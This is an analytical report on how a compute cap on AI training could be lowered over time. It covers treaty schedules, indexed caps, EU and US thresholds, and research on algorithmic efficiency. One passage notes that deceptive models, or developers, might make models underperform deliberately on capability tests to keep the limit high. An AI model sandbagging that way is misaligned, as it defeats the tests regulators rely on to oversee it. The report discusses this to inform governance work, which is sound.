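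There is probably a floor on the training compute a given capability requires, but nobody has shown that it is high enough for a permanent cap to work. It would have to be above what people can compute without being noticed, and the human brain is some evidence that it is lower. The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored can perform 10^24 FLOP in five years.

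## How could the limit be lowered, and by whom?

Governments could lower a compute cap in four ways: on a schedule fixed in advance, in step with measured gains in efficiency, at the discretion of an agency, or whenever a model trained under the cap does too well on a capability test. All four require someone to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, but they differ in who makes the estimate, when they make it, and what happens to the cap if governments disagree about the estimate.

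### A schedule fixed in advance

A treaty could divide the limit by the same factor every year. If the limit starts at C FLOP and the yearly factor is s, the limit after t years is C / s^t. Once the treaty is in force, nobody has to measure algorithmic progress to set the limit. Governments negotiate s once, and a country that later wants a slower schedule has to persuade the others to reopen the treaty. Developers can see years ahead what they will be allowed to train, but a company planning a large run would try to finish it before the next reduction.

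The schedule fails if s is wrong. Algorithms improve at their own rate, g, whatever the treaty assumes. The effective compute that the cap permits, in today's FLOP, is therefore

C × (g / s)^t

which stays constant only if s equals g.

Suppose the limit starts at 10^27 FLOP and a treaty cuts it to a third each year to offset an expected tripling in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency actually grows tenfold each year, then after three years the limit is 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but each operation achieves as much as 1,000 do today. Developers could then use the equivalent of 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP today, 37 times the intended amount. If the treaty instead cuts the limit to a tenth each year and efficiency only triples, the limit after three years is 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's starting figure. That allows the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, 1/37 of the intended amount.

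| Years | Limit if the treaty assumes 3× | Effective compute permitted if the true rate is 10× | Limit if the treaty assumes 10× | Effective compute permitted if the true rate is 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^29 | 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

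On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 37-fold difference in compute corresponds to slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

If the schedule is too slow, a developer might legally train the system that the treaty was meant to prevent, and nobody could undo that. Even a slow schedule is much better than a fixed limit, which would be 1,000 times too high after the same three years. If the schedule is too fast, it forbids models that the treaty meant to allow, and the world loses whatever they would have contributed to medicine or science. Governments can raise the limit once they notice, but they can't recover the lost years. An unnecessarily low limit also gives companies and countries more reason to cheat or leave. People who expect superintelligence to be fatal will worry far more about a schedule that is too slow, while people who think that danger is remote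 will worry more about one that is too fast.

Setting the initial limit lower as a safety margin reduces the error if the schedule then lowers it too slowly, but increases the error if the schedule is too fast. Suppose the limit starts at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27. If the schedule assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the limit is 3.7 times too high after three years rather than 37 times. If the two rates are swapped, the limit is 370 times too low. When the schedule is too slow, the growing error uses up the tenfold margin in just under two years.

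Governments could instead pick a rate between the two. Dividing the cap by 5.5 each year would leave it about six times too high or too low after three years, depending on which rate was right. Or they could correct the schedule as they learn more. Yearly corrections would keep the error from growing much beyond 3.3×, provided governments could tell by the first correction which rate was right.

### Holding effective compute constant

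An indexed cap would make that correction automatically. If the compute needed to reach some reference capability falls to a fifth, the limit also falls to a fifth, so in theory the permitted effective compute stays constant.

Regulators would need to know the training compute and capability of many models, measured in the same way year after year. The index has to follow the fall in compute needed to reach the capability that the original cap allowed. No model had used 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre proposed that figure as a cap, so regulators would have to measure the rate of decline on smaller models and hope that it also held at the cap.

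In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute as a legal metric. They point out that it is only as good as the performance measure behind it. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Capability tests track risk more closely, but their scores can jump suddenly. Researchers also disagree about whether to test a model before or after post-training, and about which prompting techniques to allow. Unlike a FLOP count, effective compute can't be measured until a model is finished, and forecasts of it are unreliable. Outsiders might need a company's secrets to check the figure, and publishing it could show competitors how good the company's algorithms are.

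Heim and Koessler thought a standard basket of tests might eventually turn effective compute into something like GDP per capita for AI, but for the time being they considered it suitable only for use inside companies.

Their objections apply less strongly to an indexed cap than to a rule that assigns an effective-compute figure to every model. The index needs only one rate for the whole industry, and the law would still state the limit in ordinary FLOP, so a developer could check a planned run in advance. But people would then argue over the index instead. A government that wanted a looser cap would favor tests on which progress looked slow. A company could keep the limit higher for everyone by withholding its most efficient models from the testers or training them to do badly on the tests.

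An index also reacts late, because a new technique doesn't affect it until someone has used the technique in a model and someone else has tested that model. Measuring more often would help only a little. In two months, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.2 if the yearly rate is 3× and by 1.5 if it is 10×, and existing measurements are much too noisy to distinguish the two.

### What Anthropic did with effective compute

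A company knows its own methods, so it should be able to measure effective compute better than a regulator can. Heim and Koessler cite safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of how companies could use effective compute to decide when to test a model.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six, saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

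Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold rule and defined its metric, effective compute. A K-fold increase meant that performance improved as much as it would if the baseline model had K times more training compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training on a weighted set of tasks in areas such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. Anthropic had no way to express improvements made after pre-training in the same units, so it counted them in months.

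The same policy used effective compute to set something close to a cap. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security than it could yet provide, it would pause training any other model that reached the same effective compute.

None of these rules remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. A footnote in the policy still includes a similar idea, with the example that three times more compute and three times better algorithms make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

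Anthropic also abandoned a fixed safety margin. Its 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous capabilities. The 2024 revision dropped it because, according to Anthropic, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A regulator with less access to the models would find it at least as hard to choose a size. But Anthropic was setting rules for itself and could replace a metric with its own judgment whenever that seemed more practical. Rival governments that don't trust each other's judgment have more reason to accept a crude formula.

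### Leaving the decision to an agency

Most proposals for a cap let an agency or council review the evidence and set a new limit at its discretion. It can then account for developments that no formula anticipates, such as a sudden breakthrough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators have the power to act quickly on its advice.

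Heim and Koessler also think that regulators should be able to change thresholds, and should consider doing so at least every couple of months, or more often if progress speeds up. They discuss a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, but would still let regulators override it. Such a rule could work for a regulatory trigger but makes no sense for a cap, because the cap would itself determine how large the largest run could be.

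Heim and Koessler don't think that better algorithms always justify a lower threshold. If the threshold is meant to track a constant level of capability, it should fall as fast as efficiency improves. But that capability may become less dangerous as society learns to deal with it, or if AI helps defenders more than attackers, and then the threshold could fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise. It could also rise if researchers found that the models above it were harmless. As better algorithms and cheaper chips allow start-ups and universities to carry out powerful training runs, regulators might also raise the threshold to spare them the paperwork. Heim and Koessler note that raising it because chips have become cheaper means accepting more risk.

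These reasons for raising a threshold are weaker for a cap. Defenders can prepare for AI-assisted hacking, but it is much less clear how society would adapt to a superintelligence. Researchers also can't discover that models above the cap are harmless if nobody is allowed to train them.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by Ansari, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold used only as a first filter doesn't have to be accurate. A cap isn't a first filter, so whoever sets it has to get the number roughly right.

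An agency can dispute its own evidence or fail to act. If the United States or China vetoed a reduction under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the old limit would remain in force and permit stronger models every month as algorithms improved. A treaty could instead lower the limit on a schedule unless the council agreed to stop. A country that wanted to delay a reduction would then have to persuade its rivals, rather than simply veto it as the draft allows.

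Outside pressure would mostly be against lowering the limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and to gain money and influence over time. Few organizations would benefit from a lower limit in the year it was lowered, while the companies whose next model it would forbid would lose a great deal.

### Waiting for a model to pass a test

Al Ramiah and colleagues recognize that an expert panel still needs a way to choose the threshold. They propose testing models on a broad range of abilities and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model needed. The tests would only have to show that developers were getting more performance from each operation, which is easier than anticipating every way a model could do harm.

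Suppose the best model trained with 10^25 FLOP today gets a certain score, and next year a model gets the same score with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit would then fall by the same factor of five. Unlike a schedule, this rule lowers the limit only as much as developers have reduced the compute needed for a given score.

A developer could dispute the test result by arguing that its model had memorized the questions or reasoned for longer, and that its training was no more efficient than before. If a developer expected a good score to lower its limit, it would also have a reason to make its model do badly. Heim and Koessler warn that deceptive models might also underperform deliberately. They point out that small changes to a prompt's wording can change the results a lot, and that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the tests are imprecise and would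 add a substantial safety margin, but don't say how large.

Even an accurate test can't be run on a model until the model has been trained. If efficiency improves gradually, this delay may not matter, because the first model to trigger a lower limit will be only slightly more capable than regulators intended. But after a jump like the one from LSTMs to transformers, that model could already be dangerous.

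Regulators could reduce this delay by testing during training. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could ask for copies of a partly trained model, and the technical body could pause the run, or a whole class of runs, if it saw worrying abilities. This would work best for abilities that appear gradually. It would also miss any runs that regulators didn't know about.

### What a lower limit can't fix

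Lowering the cap affects only future training. A model trained legally before the reduction remains just as capable, and its owner now has something that competitors are no longer allowed to build. If that model is dangerous, governments have to control how people use it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes two ways to do so. Inspectors could look for forbidden uses, such as designing biological weapons, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover even small clusters, and Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult.

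Developers could also keep improving the old models. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. An ordinary round of fine-tuning for a 10^25 FLOP model could therefore stay below 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit on post-training. Heim and Koessler suggest setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future post-training methods. They expected these methods to improve gradually and not to make up for several generations of larger models. The estimated tenfold gain from early reasoning models suggests that a single advance could use up that tenfold margin.

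As the limit falls, it also restricts people who don't intend to build a superintelligence. A cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls tenfold each year would reach 10^22 in five years, and even MIRI would require no permission for training below that level. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biology tools, such as programs that predict protein shapes, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A cap falling tenfold a year would therefore reach those tools about two years after it reached general-purpose models.

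Exemptions could protect such work, but someone would have to decide what qualifies, and a developer might describe a general model as a medical one. AI itself is also hard to define. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

After every reduction, inspectors would also have to find smaller clusters, which takes time. The agreement by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to locate their clusters and move them to declared sites when it first takes effect. Unless the council approved it, an emergency change to the permitted cluster size would lapse after thirty days, quite possibly before inspectors had found the chips it newly covered.

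The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments could similarly decide not to lower a compute cap below the level they can enforce, but better algorithms would keep making the permitted training runs more powerful.

Finally, whoever lowers the limit needs data that companies rarely publish. A treaty could require companies to hand it over, as MIRI's would, so the technical body would know much more than today's researchers do. Other countries would still have to trust its calculations, because the agreement would keep the underlying data confidential. The data might also show little progress while someone elsewhere was doing much better with an unapproved method, because monitored runs would be limited to approved techniques.

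### Start low, or lower later?

These difficulties are a reason to set a low limit from the start. Governments then don't have to deal with many powerful models trained before the first reductions, and they start inspecting small clusters while most AI chips are still in a few large data centers. Barnett recommends acting early, partly because societies that have come to depend on AI improving every year will find it harder to stop. Starting low also means governments have to get through one very difficult negotiation rather than a new argument over each reduction.

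But a low limit gives up more benefits at once. Heim and Koessler sorted possible thresholds by whether they lay above, at or below the largest training runs of 2024, and put the lowest group at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. They called such a threshold very cautious, with a large margin of safety but the greatest chance of catching models that turn out to be harmless. Their threshold would trigger tests and reports, while MIRI's cap, at the bottom of that range, forbids the training altogether. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also impose costs on industry and financial markets. Under Aguirre's 10^27 limit, companies could at first have kept training models as large as any that existed. If danger begins well above that level, starting at 10^24 would give up years of useful models without making anyone safer.

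A low starting limit doesn't remove the need for reductions. If efficiency grows tenfold annually, starting at 10^24 only postpones them by about three years, and governments then have smaller runs to find and less room to lower the limit further. The choice of starting limit therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts the agency to lower it in time. If the agency would do so, a higher start restricts fewer training runs and adds little risk. If the United States and China are likely to block each other's proposals, the limit they first agree on may be the only one they ever have, so it should be low enough to stay effective as algorithms improve.

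## What has happened when lawmakers tried to keep thresholds current?

No government has adopted a compute cap, so nobody knows how well a government would lower one. The closest evidence comes from the compute thresholds that trigger regulation, which have hardly changed. The EU chose its threshold in 2023 and had not changed it by July 2026, although the law requires the European Commission to update it when necessary. The US government withdrew two thresholds without ever revising them, and California's first formal review is due at the start of 2027. In Europe, where the threshold has been most disputed, governments and companies have mostly asked for a higher one.

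### Europe's 10^25

The AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, a rule the Commission writes itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The current wording, on the Commission's *Article 51* page, requires an amendment whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

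Even if efficiency grows tenfold a year, it grows only 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. That procedure would therefore be fast enough for a cap with a reasonable margin, but getting it started has been harder.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register proposed 10^26 FLOP, arguing that the existing threshold would catch less capable models than the law intended. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

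In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

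The European Union amended much of the AI Act in 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55, which include the training-compute threshold, unchanged. The threshold in the official text of July 27 is still 10^25. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break the rules for general-purpose models, so it began enforcement with a threshold dating from 2023.

The Commission did change a less important threshold. In April 2025 it consulted on guidelines that treated 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. The final version, in July, raised the threshold to 10^23. This was an easy change to make because guidelines aren't legally binding.

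This is only weak evidence about whether an agency would lower a cap in time. The Commission had no deadline, and nobody with much influence was asking it for a lower number. Delay is also riskier with a cap, because an unchanged cap permits stronger models each year as algorithms become more efficient. A regulator that leaves a trigger unchanged errs on the side of caution, since more models come under supervision each year while training budgets grow.

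### More models over the line

In Europe, the pressure is to raise the threshold, because developers have been using more compute to train their models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites growth of 4 to 5 times a year in the training compute of leading models. In the database the paper used, only four models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. There were 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, two of which had passed 10^26.

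To forecast the numbers up to 2028, Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computation available for AI would grow about 4.1× a year, a weighted average of a published forecast of 3.4× and a historical rate of 6.3×. They assigned 40% of that computation to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

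The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each line, with the 90% range in parentheses.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

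Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would give only roughly two years of relief, because about as many models pass 10^26 by the end of 2027 as pass 10^25 by the end of 2025. The last column suggests that without Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, developers would release about 27 models above that limit by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023, and the true counts all fell inside their 90% ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had fitted it to data from the same years and some of the ranges were wide. The database also includes only notable models, such as those with high costs or many users, so it probably misses some. On the other hand, the forecast will be too high if growth in training budgets slows.

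The totals also include models that the EU wouldn't regulate because they will be available only in China, and image and video generators, which the law may not cover. Kumar and Manning warn that companies might release fewer large models to avoid the rules.

Regulators can respond to this growth either by hiring more staff and reducing the duties on less risky models, or by narrowing the rule. Kumar and Manning present both options as reasonable. If the staff doesn't grow, each model may get less attention under a threshold that covers 165 models than under one that covers 30, so someone who wants strict oversight of the most dangerous models could reasonably favor a higher threshold.

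### Two complaints about one number

Companies complain that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers too many models, while others object that it leaves too many out. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes how efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the threshold by letting developers build capable models with less training compute.

Both complaints can be right. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it above the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about a quarter of that, which puts it below, yet it scores 90% on the MMLU exam when it reasons at length, compared with 86% for GPT-4. A company that trains a mediocre model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP still has to notify the Commission.

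The two sides also want the threshold to serve different purposes. One is to identify the most advanced models of the day, in which case the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Better algorithms that everyone uses don't change this much, because the largest models benefit from them too and usually stay ahead. The other purpose is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, in which case the threshold should fall as algorithms become more efficient.

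Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two and a half years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need to rise 43-fold, to 4.3 × 10^26, to keep tracking the most advanced models. To keep tracking a fixed ability, it would need to fall 16-fold, to 6.4 × 10^23. These two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 700, and the original is far from both.

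The AI Act's threshold is mostly meant to identify the most advanced models, so the Act's mention of algorithmic improvements doesn't commit lawmakers to lowering it. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence has to be tied to a fixed level of capability, because a dangerous system remains dangerous after someone builds a stronger one. European calls to raise the Act's threshold therefore don't justify raising such a cap.

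The European Commission can still designate an efficient model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but someone has to notice the model first. The Commission doesn't expect developers below the threshold to notify it unless it has already designated their model.

The accounting rule widens this gap because developers who use artificial training data needn't count the compute used to train the model that generated it. If a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distills it into a student model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate the text, the student stays under the threshold. Under Aguirre's rule, the student's total would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

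Regulators may at least get better information. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has considered combining forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute and data from across the industry.

### The American 10^26

US thresholds have mostly been ten times as high as Europe's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations and a lower one at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second.

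These figures applied only until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, which the order required it to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed permanent reporting rules that kept the 10^26 figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules became final.

A second federal threshold lasted even less time. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, export controls that restricted the transfer of some models above 10^26 FLOP. The Department of Commerce could have adjusted that number as well. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

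These two episodes show that a new government can remove a threshold altogether, which matters more for a cap that has to last for decades. A treaty is harder to abandon than an executive order, but countries can withdraw from treaties too. Neither episode shows whether the department would have kept its figures up to date.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold have to publish certain safety information, and the heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. By January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider, among other things, federal and international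 thresholds and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another law to make them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set a new threshold itself from 2027, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

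New York's RAISE Act shows that adding a dollar threshold to a compute threshold gives lawmakers another number to keep current. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, so a model could exceed the compute threshold but still be too cheap for the law to cover. As chips get cheaper, the law would exclude even larger models. It also covered any model distilled from a covered one at a cost of more than $5 million.

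Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it, modeled on California's law and including its $500 million revenue test. The agreement kept the 10^26 figure and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report every year.

An annual review followed by legislation may be quick enough for disclosure duties, but a cap would need a faster process. If the review and the new law together take two years, and efficiency triples annually, developers will need only a ninth as much compute to reach a given capability by the time the new limit applies.

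### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A regulator could avoid repeated revisions by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that a regulator would update every three months. It would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model at the start of the period.

The median forecast is that a threshold tied to the largest training run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges spanning 6 to 35. A narrower rule, covering only models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, would cover 6 to 8. These numbers stay almost flat because the threshold rises as training runs grow. An agency could plan its staffing around them, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a larger number of new models each year.

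The disadvantage is that models can become exempt even though they are as dangerous as ones the regulator used to examine. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon, and the regulator examines it because the record is 5 × 10^26. Once the record reaches 10^28, the threshold is 10^27 and a new model with the same ability is exempt. Better algorithms would also allow developers to train such a model with less compute. Kumar and Manning therefore say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

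A relative threshold used as a cap would immediately become fixed. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10^27 FLOP, and a law forbids any run of more than a tenth of the record. The limit would stay at 10^26 FLOP because nobody could legally set a new record. Like any fixed cap, it would then weaken as algorithms became more efficient.

Tying the limit to the largest training run of the past year wouldn't keep it current. If the limit were a tenth of that run and started at 10^26 FLOP, it would fall to at most 10^25 in the second year and at most 10^24 in the third, however fast or slowly algorithms improved. If the law instead allowed runs up to twice the record, the limit would double every time a developer used its full allowance. The limit needs a reference point outside the training runs it permits, such as a fixed level of ability or a measured rate of efficiency improvement.

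### Poor proxy or cheap first filter?

Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes the best-known case against FLOP thresholds. Hooker points out that small models often beat much larger ones released a year or so earlier. For example, Hooker says that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and was released seven months earlier, in September 2023.

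Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens compared with 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24. The gap in compute is therefore only about fivefold, but it still supports Hooker's point.

Hooker adds that developers can improve a finished model while barely increasing its training-compute total, for instance by giving it tools or letting it search for information. If governments do use compute, Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

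In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of models. They consider training compute a poor guide to which models deserve attention, and one that goes out of date quickly, especially now that models gain so much from reasoning at length. They suggest applying rules to companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. Such rules would cover a company's security and its internal use of AI as well as its individual models. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction, but a company still has to train a model with more than 10^26 operations before most of the law applies.

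Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy", though the phrase apparently refers to the lower 10^23 line. Defenders reply, as Heim and Koessler do, that a first filter only has to be cheap and roughly right. The great majority of developers stay far below 10^25 FLOP, so they never have to pay for tests of what their models can do.

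In the EU, an inaccurate threshold does limited damage because companies can contest a classification and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. These remedies are slow, though, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers a company's evidence.

A ban on training doesn't allow such corrections, so the argument that a threshold is only a first filter doesn't justify a cap. The argument does apply to the lower tier of MIRI's agreement, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where inspectors can still approve a run.

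Advocates of a cap need a different answer to Hooker's criticism, and they have one for part of it. Falcon and Llama show that compute is a poor way to rank models by ability, but a cap only has to be low enough that no training run below it can produce a superintelligence. That could be true even if half the models allowed under the cap were better than their FLOP totals suggest.

Hooker's complaint that fixed numbers quickly become outdated is harder to answer, because a cap can't use the suggested remedy, a threshold that moves with newly released models. Ball's alternative, spending figures, can't replace a cap either. They can identify the companies that most need inspecting, but a prohibition still has to specify what those companies may not build.

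## Would a cap itself slow the improvement of algorithms?

A cap on training might slow the improvement of algorithms a little, but probably not enough to keep a fixed limit from weakening. Researchers developed the main techniques used in two leading open models of 2024 with less compute than either MIRI's cap or Aguirre's would allow. A cap would also free chips for smaller experiments, and it wouldn't stop developers from using existing AI models to search for better algorithms.

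### Why a cap might slow research

AI companies can't trust a new technique just because it helps a small model. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale," according to Epoch AI. Conversely, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Developers therefore test ideas in larger and larger runs. If a cap forbids the largest runs, some good ideas may go undiscovered, so governments might not have to lower the limit as often.

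Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies may find it harder to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms if their computing capacity grows more slowly. But that argument is about a company's total computing capacity, whereas a cap limits the size of each training run. A company that could have made one run of 10^27 FLOP can use the same chips for 1,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, each as large as MIRI's cap allows.

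### Barnett's 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it takes to develop new methods by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, a way of removing duplicate text, and several methods for splitting a training run across many chips. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP for every model the researchers had trained, and noted the combined speed of their hardware.

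The experiments behind the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about a day. A method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once took the most, at 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these nine produce the same result as an older method, but faster, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware, though. Developing one method for dividing a model among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

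Excluding the nine innovations that used the least compute, the FLOP used to develop each innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1× a year. Hardware performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. These caps are stricter than those in the treaty proposals because they limit all the computing a researcher or company does in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, or the hardware it may own. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

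The table shows how many innovations on Barnett's list fit within various totals. The last column leaves out 13 that are mathematically equivalent to older methods. These mostly save time or memory, so they do little to weaken a cap on operations.

| Limit on total FLOP for an innovation's experiments | All 36 innovations | The 23 that aren't mathematically equivalent to older methods |
|---|---|---|
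| 10^20 | 14 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 18 | 7 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 12 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 16 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 23 |

All 36 fit within 10^24 FLOP, even though these totals cover every experiment in a paper and MIRI's cap would apply to each run separately. A much tighter limit would matter more than Barnett's conclusion suggests. At 10^21 FLOP, half of the full list would still fit, but less than a third of the innovations in the last column would.

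If compute requirements keep rising at the same rate, the median innovation that takes a significant amount of compute will need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. That concern would apply to a cap on a company's total research compute, since under MIRI's plan researchers could still spread the total over several smaller runs.

Barnett's totals understate the compute used for research because published papers leave out failed experiments. But researchers had plenty of compute and could probably have managed with less. The study also excludes post-training and any methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret.

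Confirming an idea can also take more compute than finding it. Barnett counts 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for finding the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. DeepMind confirmed the correction by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took another 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Even the combined total is below MIRI's cap.

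A bigger problem is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, however much it helps, so a cap that blocks half the innovations might block almost all the progress or hardly any.

### Which advances depend on scale?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), estimates the gains from individual algorithmic advances. It calls an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains in small and large training runs. A compute-dependent advance greatly improves large runs but barely helps small ones, or even makes them worse.

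They calculated the transformer's efficiency gain from figures in the paper that introduced the architecture. The best earlier English-to-German translation system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, compared with 3.3 × 10^18 for the smaller transformer, a gain of about 20×. A comparison between larger systems gave about 50×.

| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain in training | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
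| Transformer | Processes all the words of a passage at once | 20×–50× | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | 7×–11× | Compute-dependent |
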